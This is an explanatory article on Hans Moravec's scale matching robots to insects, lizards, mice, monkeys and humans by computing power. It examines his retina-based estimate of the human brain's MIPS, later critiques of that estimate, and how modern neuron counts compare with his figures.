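# Moravec's ranking of robots by animal-equivalent computing power, from insect to human

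## What is Moravec's ranking of robots by animal-sized computing power?

Moravec's ranking matches robots to animals by computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast a computer would have to run to do the work of an animal's nervous system, then ranked robots by the computers that controlled them. The robots of the 1990s ranked level with insects. He placed four kinds of robot that nobody had yet built above them, with computers to match a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human.

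The unit is MIPS, short for million instructions per second. One instruction is a very small piece of work, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the sum in memory. The best-known version of the scale appeared in *Scientific American* in December 1999, where Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, gave these figures:

| Level | MIPS | Place in the scheme | Increase over the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
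| Insect | 10 | Commercial mobile robots of the 1990s | |
| Lizard | 5,000 | First generation of universal robots | 500 times |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Second generation | 20 times |
| Monkey | 5 million | Third generation | 50 times |
| Human | 100 million | Fourth generation | 20 times |

The insect level describes robots that Moravec knew at first hand. About 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide, mostly factory and warehouse carts that followed wires under the floor. The most advanced ones navigated by landmarks such as bar codes on walls, and 10 MIPS was just enough to track a few landmarks on each stretch of the route. If someone moved a bar code or blocked a corridor, the robot got lost, much like an ant whose scent trail is interrupted. The lizard, mouse, monkey and human levels are Moravec's forecasts for about 2010 to 2040.

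Moravec meant the figures to be right only to the nearest power of ten, and he later revised some of them. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) gave the lizard 10,000 MIPS and the mouse 300,000. The online version of Scientific American's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, which Moravec updated in 2008, gives the lizard 20,000 MIPS. The 1999 scale rises by a factor of ten million from insect to human, so a fourfold change in the lizard's figure matters little.

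Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, drew on thirty years of robot vision research to estimate what each tenfold increase in computing power makes possible. By his estimate, a program running at 1 MIPS can track a white line, one at 10 MIPS can follow a complicated patch of grey, as cruise missiles did, and one at 100 MIPS can follow something as irregular as a road. He thought 1,000 MIPS adequate for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 MIPS enough to find objects in clutter. He had almost no experimental evidence beyond that point.

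### Universal computers and universal robots

A universal computer can follow any set of instructions, so the same machine can do a payroll or play chess depending on its program. Nearly all modern computers are of this kind. A universal robot applies the idea to physical work. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wanted a mass-produced machine that would do for chores what the personal computer does for data. Its owner would load one program to clean the bathroom and another to weed the lawn. The factory carts of the 1990s were much less flexible. They followed guide wires that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to lay under a concrete floor, and their routes were then fixed.

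The MIPS figure beside an animal in the table is Moravec's estimate of the smallest universal computer that could mimic the animal's behaviour. It doesn't measure how many sums the animal could do, because brains are not universal in this sense. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was similarly specialised. Its special chips handled chess moves at a speed that Moravec put at 3 million MIPS, but the machine managed only about a thousand MIPS at any other task. He rated the human brain at 100 million MIPS for the things it does well, but at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second, for general calculation.

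### The Stanford Cart

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948. He built his first robot at ten, from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*. After earning a doctorate at Stanford, he moved to Carnegie Mellon's new Robotics Institute in 1980, where he worked on ways for robots to map their surroundings. He also wrote two books on the future of machine intelligence, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). In February 2003, he and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid, a Pittsburgh company that makes self-navigating vehicles for warehouses and factories. He became its chief scientist.

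Moravec then more or less disappeared from public debate for almost two decades, until he agreed to an interview in April 2026, according to Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026). Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of that interview, reports that Moravec, at 77, thought AI was developing broadly as he had predicted, but admitted one large misjudgement. He had expected programmers to write advanced AI piece by piece, and had not foreseen that neural networks would get so far by forming their own structure from data.

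His belief in computing power goes back to his doctoral work. The Stanford Cart was an electric vehicle about the size of a card table, with a television camera on top and a radio link to a mainframe computer. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, presented it as an attempt to give a machine "a few of the attributes of higher animals". The Cart slid its camera from side to side, taking pictures from several positions. The program picked out a few dozen corners of objects, used their shifts between pictures to work out how far away they were, and planned a path around the objects. The Cart then rolled forward one metre, stopped, and began again.

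The Stanford Cart needed about ten minutes of computing per metre on a 1 MIPS machine and took five hours to cross a room, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979*. Although this was the state of the art, the Cart still blundered every few tens of metres. In *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance*, Moravec (1981) reported successful runs over several 20-metre courses that each required three or four swerves. In *Robots*, a talk he gave in about 2000, Moravec called the performance "sluglike".

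At ten minutes per metre on a computer running a million instructions a second, the Cart used 600 million instructions for every metre. To run the same program at a walking pace of one metre a second, it would have needed a computer of about 600 MIPS, and the program produced only a sparse map of a few dozen points. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that even simple stereoscopic vision had made the shortage of computing power obvious to him by the early 1970s. If the laboratory's mainframe could not do that much in real time, the work of a whole nervous system was even further off.

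Moravec's supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. He held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec has described this position as the orthodoxy of the time. Computing became steadily cheaper through the 1970s and 1980s, but robot laboratories used the gain to get smaller computers and more of them, each still running at about 1 MIPS. The power available to a research robot passed 10 and then 100 MIPS only in the 1990s, and high-end desktop computers had reached 1,000 MIPS by 1999.

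### Moravec's paradox

McCarthy had some reason for his confidence. By the mid-1960s computers could prove geometry theorems, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers, and Moravec granted that the pure reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen. Around 1970 researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to the same sort of computer. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and sometimes failed. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that could compete with the world's hundred best chess players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces on a board would still have been complicated and unreliable.

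People now call this Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning people find hard is easy for machines, while seeing and moving, which a one-year-old does without effort, are very difficult for them. Moravec described it in much these words in *Mind Children*, and other roboticists of the 1980s made the same observation. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that people find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

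Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on finding food and escaping predators, so hundreds of millions of years of selection went into the parts of the brain that see and move. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because the brain is not well organised for it and we do it badly. Perception feels easy because we are very good at it, and it doesn't impress us because other people and most animals are very good at it too.

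On this view, early computers seemed powerful only because people compared them with humans at tasks humans do badly. In 1991 Moravec estimated that an average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning tasks such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense. He used pi to illustrate the difference in arithmetic. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century calculating it by hand to 707 decimal places and went wrong after the 527th, whereas a computer being tested in 1989 produced more than a billion.

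The paradox also explains why the ranking starts from animals. If most of what a human brain does is the seeing and moving it shares with other animals, a robot's ability to cross a room is a better measure of machines' progress than a program's ability to play chess. Animals' nervous systems also come in a graded series of sizes, which roboticists can compare their machines with. Moravec wanted roboticists to follow roughly evolution's route, adding a few abilities at a time. They would add reasoning programs only near the end, in the human-level machine.

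The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs, but researchers seldom discuss these because they find them uninteresting. The tasks they do discuss make the paradox look like a law of nature. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, since reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill. He points out that computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved abruptly around 2012.

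The complaint about sampling seems right, and it counts against using the paradox to predict which abilities machines will gain next. It weakens the ranking less, because the ranking requires only that seeing and moving take far more computing than the reasoning programs of the 1970s and 1980s used. The Cart is fair evidence for that, though a more efficient program might have needed less computing. Narayanan's own account of the breakthrough in vision gives Moravec some support. He writes that the ideas behind it dated largely from the 1980s, but the breakthrough came only after researchers began running them on graphics processors, which are much faster at this kind of work.

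### Matching an animal's hardware and matching its behaviour

Apple's iBook laptop sold for $1,600 in 1999 and ran at more than 500 MIPS. Moravec estimated that an insect needs a good deal less computing power than that, and he wrote that the personal computers of that year "beat certain insects". To find food, dodge a swatting hand or land on a leaf, an iBook would also need a suitable body and a program.

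The laptop had hardware equivalence with the insect, meaning that, by Moravec's estimate, it had enough processing power to do the work of the insect's nervous system, regardless of its software. Behavioural equivalence would mean that a machine could actually do what the insect does. A machine with computing power near the bottom of the scale can also do things that no insect can, such as keeping to a lane on a motorway. In October 1995 Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, drove from Washington to San Diego and steered itself for more than 95 per cent of the time. Its navigation system used a 25-MIPS laptop.

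The ranking measures computing power. Its link to behaviour is a hypothesis, and Moravec usually worded it as one. The caption to his 2003 chart lists animals whose behaviour "should be within reach" of a computer with a given rating. In 1999 he also said he would be proved wrong if robots with enough computing power to match a whole brain still lacked some particular skill that the animal or person has. He saw no sign of this, but hardly anyone could have tested it then, because the computers that robots carried were still less powerful than a lizard's brain on his scale. The largest supercomputers reached a few million MIPS, not far short of the monkey, but their owners used them to simulate physics.

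## How does a patch of retina yield a computing figure for the whole brain?

Moravec extrapolated his figure of 100 million MIPS for the human brain from the retina, the thin sheet of nervous tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is an outlying piece of the brain that neuroscientists can study in living animals, so they understand its circuits unusually well. Roboticists had written programs that do some of the same work on camera images. Moravec compared the retina with these programs to get a rate, the retina calibration, for converting nervous tissue into computing power, and applied it to the whole brain.

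### The calculation of 1998

A human retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells feed several layers of other cells, the last of which consists of about a million ganglion cells, and the fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal about one small region of the image, roughly whether it contains an edge or something moving. Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video picture. The arithmetic is short:

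- 1 million regions × 10 detections a second = 10 million detections a second
- 10 million detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume divided by the retina's) = 100 million MIPS

In the *Scientific American* article a year later, Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by weight. He counted only the tenth of a millimetre of the retina that processes the image, leaving out the light sensors, and put its weight at 0.02 gram. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives 75 million MIPS. He rounded this up to 100 million.

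The inputs are all round numbers. Ten updates a second is about the rate at which separate pictures start to blur together, although people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. In a similar estimate from 1989, *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle allowed 100 updates a second and so got ten times as much computing for the retina. He also used 100 steps per detection, a number he got from the vision researcher Tom Binford.

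Estimates of the retina's size differ widely. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the calculation in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He compares Moravec's 0.02 gram with an estimate of 0.4 gram by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. Most of the difference is in the area. Moravec described a patch about two centimetres across, or some 300 square millimetres, while Sarpeshkar's retina covers 2,500. With Sarpeshkar's estimate, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and the same calculation gives 4 million MIPS for the whole brain. That is less than Moravec's figure for a monkey, though the monkey's figure would have to fall as well.

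Dividing 100 million MIPS among the brain's 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure is for functional imitation, in which an efficient program reproduces what a group of about a thousand neurons does without copying the cells. Emulation, which simulates the neurons and their connections, would take more computing, perhaps much more.

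Imitating a circuit's function takes less computing power because the programmer knows what the circuit is for and can look for a quicker way to do it. The retina's task is understood fairly well. But Carlsmith points out that in most of the brain, beyond the outer parts of the senses and the control of movement, neuroscientists don't know what task a given circuit performs. So 100 million MIPS is an estimate of the computing power that would be enough to run programs nobody yet knows how to write.

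### The figures of the 1970s

Moravec first tried to estimate the brain's computing power while he was working on the Stanford Cart. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay dated 12 May 1976, he compared nervous systems with the computers of the day (Moravec, 1976). He revised his estimate in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). Using two methods, he estimated that the human nervous system was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, then the standard machine in AI laboratories.

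One of Moravec's estimates started from vision. He assumed that the visual cortex, which processes sight, computes as intensively as the retina and is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation. At ten images a second, human vision would then perform 10,000 operations a second, each on a picture of a million points. A PDP-10 running efficient hand-written code took at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec divided this figure by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and estimated that vision alone would require about 100,000 PDP-10s.

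At the essay's rough figure of a microsecond per instruction, 160 seconds for a million points is 160 instructions per point. Moravec's later calculation used a similar figure, 100 instructions, so this part of his estimate hardly changed in twenty years.

The other way was an attempt to measure computing without reference to any particular task. Moravec reasoned that a thing which computes a lot changes state in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a rock is highly predictable. Information theory has a measure for this. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states, and the move takes a time t, then

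compute power = log₂ N / t

and the answer is in bits per second. In one microsecond a PDP-10 could execute any of 2⁵ instructions, using any of 2⁴ registers and any of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ combinations, or 27 bits per microsecond. Moravec cut the resulting 27 million bits per second to 8.5 million, mainly because different sequences of instructions can end in the same state.

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change every millisecond. The number of possible next states, N, is 2 to the power of 40 billion, so log₂ N is 40 billion. Dividing by a thousandth of a second gives 40 trillion bits per second. This is nearly five million times the PDP-10's score, though Moravec gave the ratio as about a million.

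A machine can score highly on the formula by being unpredictable, even if its output is useless. Neurons firing at random would score the full 40 trillion. The score also depends heavily on how a machine's parts are organised. Moravec calculated that a processor made of 100,000 switches could reach a trillion bits per second if someone rewired it for every new task, which would put a 1970s computer within a factor of 40 of the brain. He conceded that most of the gap came from the PDP-10 being a general-purpose machine.

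McCarthy was unconvinced for a different reason. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (file dated 29 May 1976), he doubted that the field's existing ideas would be enough for human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the power Moravec was asking for.

People still read the essay. New Savanna (2026) includes an account by a computer-vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing clever systems. In early 2021, a simple system trained with vastly more computing power outperformed them, and he then discovered that Moravec had been arguing for the importance of computing power since 1976.

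### From neuron count to volume

By the mid-1980s Moravec wanted a more careful estimate for *Mind Children*. He put the retina at a billion calculations a second, or 1,000 MIPS, the same figure he used in 1998. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get 10 million MIPS for the whole brain, whereas in 1998 he multiplied by 100,000. In 1991 he equated the 10 million MIPS with ten thousand Cray 2s, then among the fastest supercomputers in the world.

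| Date | Method | Human brain, in MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Switching in neurons compared with switching in computers | about 1 million |
| 1988 | Retina × 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1998 | Retina × 100,000 | 100 million |

In 2004 Moravec recalled that he had scaled up by neuron count in 1988 and switched to volume for the later book. This doesn't quite fit the 1988 factor of 10,000. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and the retina about 100 million, so a plain count gives a factor of 1,000 and a brain of only 1 million MIPS. Leaving out the retina's light-sensitive cells, which are most of its neurons, would bring the factor close to 10,000. But *Mind Children* already remarks that the retina's neurons are "smaller and more tightly packed than average", in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. It seems likelier that Moravec knew of both ratios, 1,000 by neurons and 100,000 by volume,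 and took a value halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Using volume alone in the later book would then explain the tenfold rise.

The choice of ratio matters because scaling by volume assumes that an average neuron elsewhere in the brain does a hundred times as much computing as one in the retina. A retina that performs 1,000 MIPS with 100 million neurons averages 10 instructions a second per neuron, while the 1998 figure for the whole brain works out to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron.

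Moravec argued for scaling by brain volume rather than by number of neurons. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should get the most computation out of each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. One neuron with ten thousand synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals) might compute as much as dozens of small ones. This is reasonable, but it concerns what evolution should have done, and he had no measurements from a second brain region to test it. If energy is the constraint that matters, energy use would also be a better measure than volume, and it gives a much lower figure for the whole brain.

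Carlsmith worked out what happens to Moravec's 1,000 MIPS under each way of scaling up:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Human brain, in MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Volume or weight | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 million to 100 million |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 million to 10 million |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 million |

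Moravec's final figure is at the top of the range for volume and at the bottom of the range for synapses. The choice of measure alone changes the result by a factor of a thousand.

### Objections to the retina as a yardstick

The journal that published the 1998 calculation also published comments on it, with Moravec's answers. The economist Robin Hanson found the paper provocative but complained that it did not try to anticipate objections. Moravec replied to Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, that the paper was a popular book chapter and that he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them.

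Anders Sandberg, who has since written on brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made the most detailed criticisms. He argued that the retina is highly optimised, repeats the same pattern throughout, and has to be flat to sense light. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in much more computing. Sandberg also thought that tissues differ too much to be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

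Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He thought the estimate of 100 million MIPS could be too high or too low. The retina may have evolved to fit in more computation than average tissue, because vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin and transparent. The estimate would then be too high. Alternatively, the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to be transparent, may have evolved better solutions, which would make the estimate too low.

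Sandberg used a neuron count to put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina, a smaller ratio than Moravec's. This gives the brain a computing power of 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's estimate ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg mistakenly said that the estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small.

His other calculation does give a higher figure than Moravec's. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 100 million columns of 100 or so cells and assumed that each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 100 trillion links. If each link carries 100 pulses a second and each pulse takes one instruction to handle, the cortex needs 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

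Moravec did not accept Sandberg's method of counting switching. He answered that how much useful work a given amount of switching produces depends on how the parts are arranged, and that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". He had counted neurons' switching himself in the 1970s, but he was right to change his mind, because his old formula would give random firing a high score. Still, Sandberg's count has one advantage over the retina calibration, in that it doesn't require anyone to know what the cortex is doing.

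Another doubt is whether neurons also compute internally. In 1978 Moravec assumed that a neuron is a simple switch whose chemistry does no computing. If each neuron is a small computer, counting pulses misses most of the computation. Carlsmith cites one estimate that allows 1,000 calculations for every pulse arriving at a synapse, to cover interactions in a neuron's branches. Others he cites count proteins or the cell's internal scaffolding and are ten million times higher than Moravec's figure.

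Processing inside neurons is less of a problem for the retina calibration than for an estimate based on counting pulses. Moravec's 100 instructions represent the result of whatever chemistry goes on inside retinal neurons. The problem arises only if neurons elsewhere do more internal processing for their size, and they may. Many of the findings about computation in neurons' branches come from large cells in the cortex that have no close counterpart in the retina. However, a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends out, so a program that gets those signals right can ignore the rest of the chemistry.

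The best-supported objection is that the retina does more than Moravec assumed. Besides detecting edges and movement, it anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to come, adjusts to enormous changes in brightness and helps to suppress vision while the eye jumps. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells will respond to natural scenes, and Carlsmith estimated how much computing power two of these networks would need if extended to a million cells. He used floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, the usual unit for AI hardware. A floating-point operation is a calculation on numbers with a movable decimal point, and is only roughly comparable with an instruction.

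Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second per ganglion cell. The two networks need about 10 million and 100 million FLOP/s per cell. For the entire retina, the larger network would need about as much computing as Moravec thought sufficient for a whole brain.

Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, with good reason. The networks reproduce the pulses of individual cells, which is a stricter task than detecting what the retina detects, and their designers were not trying to make them small. He also notes that a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person needs only some 10 billion FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. That is ten times Moravec's figure for the retina, and the task includes much of what the retina does and a good deal that it doesn't. Moravec's 1,000 MIPS is probably too low for everything the retina does, but this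 comparison makes it hard to believe that it is 100,000 times too low.

### Memory and chess as cross-checks

One of Moravec's two pieces of supporting evidence concerned memory. Most of the brain's memory seems to be in its synapses, and Moravec allowed one byte, or 256 distinguishable states, for each. The brain's 100 trillion synapses would then hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS.

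Moravec had noticed the same ratio in computers, about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. The earliest electronic machines had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second, and the supercomputers of 1990 had a billion of each. A machine with this ratio takes about a second to go through its whole memory, which suits the people using it. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) used the Apple Macintosh as an example. The first model ran at half a MIPS and had an eighth of a megabyte. It seemed very fast but could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes, and its users found it intolerably slow.

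The similar ratio of memory to speed in brains and computers adds little support to Moravec's estimate. He chose a byte per synapse for convenience, although Sandberg thought modelling experience supported this choice. Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain would have given ten megabytes per MIPS instead of one, and he could have explained that ratio too, since he readily supposed that flying insects have less memory for their speed and plants more. Computers have also moved away from the one-megabyte ratio. Carlsmith lists the V100, a graphics processor that runs at about 100 trillion FLOP/s, roughly Moravec's figure for a human brain. It came with at most 32 gigabytes of memory, about 0.03% of what the ratio would require.

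The other cross-check was Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Kasparov. Its chess chips worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a person. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, as the best player in history, could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, the chess result supports the retina calibration.

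The chess comparison doesn't seem to support the retina-based estimate. Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, and one thirtieth is the value that makes the two estimates agree. If the brain were capable of 10 million MIPS, his efficiency would be about a third, and if it were capable of 10 billion, about one in three thousand. Neither sounds absurd. Moravec's own figures for mental arithmetic imply that people do sums with an efficiency of less than one part in a hundred trillion, so intuition is a poor guide to how well a brain handles a task it did not evolve for. The comparison doesn't even set a minimum for the brain's computing power, because a better program might have played as well as Deep Blue with less computing.

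Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer who also commented on the paper, accepted the chess figure to see what it implied. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators. Less than $6,000 of extra parts would then turn a good desktop computer of 1998 into a machine with Deep Blue's power that was not restricted to chess. On these assumptions, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming. Moravec replied that specialised hardware sometimes helps, but ordinary processors tend to catch up.

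### Later estimates

Most other estimates of the brain's computing power start from synapses. The usual method is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of pulses each receives per second and by the computing per pulse. Bostrom's 1998 calculation, which Carlsmith quotes, used 100 billion neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 pulses a second and 5 bits per pulse. Bostrom gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 100 billion MIPS, a thousand times Moravec's figure of the same year. Carlsmith thinks many such estimates use firing rates that are too high.

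Merkle tried both approaches and added a third. His count of synapses gave 10 billion MIPS, and his version of the retina estimate, scaled by neurons, gave 1 to 100 million MIPS. His third estimate was based on energy. A nerve pulse uses a known amount of energy to travel a millimetre along an insulated fibre, and he estimated that the brain has about 10 watts to spend on computing. That allows at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such steps a second, or 2 billion MIPS if each step counts as an instruction. He was not surprised that the retina gave the lowest answer, since adding up signals to find an edge takes more work than passing one pulse across one synapse. Moravec and Bostrom also counted different things, which probably explains much of the gap between their estimates.

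Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods to estimate how much computing would be enough to perform any task the brain can perform, given the right software. He compares this to asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge when the only example is a steel bridge. The method he trusts most models the signals between neurons and gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is very roughly 10 million to 100 billion MIPS, the unit Moravec uses, so Moravec's 1988 figure is at the bottom of the range and his 1998 figure is a little above it. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, which is about ten times Moravec's final number. He gives a less than 10 per cent chance that the brain's tasks need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, and he calls all of these back-of-the-envelope calculations.

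Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain are much higher. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulation would take between 10¹⁵ and 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on whether the simulation models whole populations of neurons or single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants chose a level of detail that would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Even the low end of the poll's range is ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

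*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a machine of human-level intelligence needs, and argues for modestly lowering Carlsmith's range for AI. It also discusses AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that such a machine would need remarkably little computing, and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that it would need orders of magnitude more. Moravec's monkey and human levels differ by only a factor of 20, well within the range of these disagreements.

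## How was each animal given its number, and does the order rank intelligence?

The retina calibration gives a rule for rating other animals by brain weight. If 0.02 gram of nervous tissue is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS, a gram is equivalent to 50,000 MIPS, so an animal's level in MIPS is its brain weight in grams times 50,000. Moravec stated this rate in his 2003 article and called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Not all of his published levels follow it. The mouse's level fits a neuron count better, and he had used neuron counts to place animals on his earliest chart.

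### The charts of 1978 and 1998

Moravec's 1978 essay has a chart that puts animals and computers on the same axes. The vertical axis is compute power in bits per second, and an animal scores about 1,000 for every neuron. The horizontal axis is based on the number of states a system could ever reach, which for a computer depends on the size of its memory. The vertical positions are roughly these:

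| Animal or machine | Compute power, in bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 1,000 |
| Sponge | 100,000 |
| Slug | 1 million |
| PDP-10 | 10 million |
| Bee, Cray supercomputer | 1 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 10 trillion |
| Human | 40 trillion |
| Sperm whale | 100 trillion |

The lower scores match neuron numbers that Moravec gave in the same essay. He estimated a hundred neurons for most animals that stay in one place, a thousand for a slug or a worm, and a million for a bee. He thought near-human intelligence took about a hundred billion. Sponges have no neurons, so the sponge's score is too high.

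The human scored only 40,000 times as high as the bee, whereas on the 1999 scale matching a human takes ten million times as much computing power as matching an insect. The sperm whale scored highest, and Moravec seems to have taken that result seriously, since he described modern man as "perhaps not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet".

Twenty years later, Moravec drew a new chart with MIPS on one axis and megabytes of memory on the other. Each division on either axis is a thousandfold step. In the caption, Moravec (1998, *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*) warned that a universal computer, because it is flexible, might use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for a single task.

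The 1998 paper that includes this chart matches a 100-MIPS robot vehicle to a housefly with 100,000 neurons. That is 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, the same average Moravec had calculated for the human brain. So he estimated the human brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by volume, then estimated the fly's from its neuron count.

### What the brains weigh

The weight rule works well for a rhesus macaque. Moravec's figure of five million MIPS for a monkey implies a brain of 100 grams, and a macaque's weighs about 90. But monkey brains vary widely in size. A marmoset's weighs about 8 grams, which gives 400,000 MIPS, much closer to Moravec's figure for a mouse than to his figure for a monkey.

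Moravec's figure for the mouse doesn't match the weight of its brain. His 100,000 MIPS implies a brain of two grams, about the size of a rat's. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.6 gram, according to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, so by weight it should need only 30,000 MIPS. His 2003 figure of 300,000 MIPS would correspond to ten mouse brains. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec allowed 50,000 MIPS for "a rat-brain's gram" of tissue but 100,000 MIPS for a mouselike robot. If he took a rat's brain to weigh a gram, as the phrase suggests, his mouse needed twice as much computing power as his rat.

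The lizard's 5,000 MIPS corresponds to 0.1 gram of brain. In 1999 Moravec gave that as the weight of a goldfish's brain, so he could have compared the first universal robot to a goldfish instead of a lizard.

Moravec's figure of 10 MIPS for an insect, at the bottom of the scale, implies a brain weighing a fifth of a milligram. A honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, so it weighs about a milligram and rates 50 MIPS. That is five times Moravec's figure, a small difference on a scale that spans a factor of ten million.

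### What a count of neurons gives

Biologists can now count neurons much more reliably than when Moravec drew his charts. They break a brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count small samples under a microscope. Raji and Potter used this method in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (2021) and got about 199,000 neurons for a fruit fly and 218,000 to 226,000 for three species of mosquito. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives 340,000 for a housefly, more than three times Moravec's number, and about 810,000 for a worker honeybee.

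*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 4.3 million neurons in the brains of female guppies. Guppies see well enough to avoid predators and choose mates, so Moravec was wrong to think in 1978 that vision with proper images requires a billion neurons. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a rhesus macaque about 6.4 billion. The usual figure for a human is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the number is uncertain, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion.

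The table compares Moravec's figures with the results of both rules, at 50,000 MIPS per gram and 1,000 instructions a second per neuron.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons | MIPS by weight | MIPS by neurons | Moravec's MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | | 199,000 | | 200 | 10 (insect) |
| Honeybee | 1 mg | 810,000 | 50 | 810 | 10 (insect) |
| Guppy | 4.8 mg | 4.3 million | 240 | 4,300 | 1,000, later 10,000 |
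| Mouse | 0.6 g | 70 million | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Macaque | 90 g | 6.4 billion | 4.5 million | 6.4 million | 5 million |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 75 million | 86 million | 100 million |

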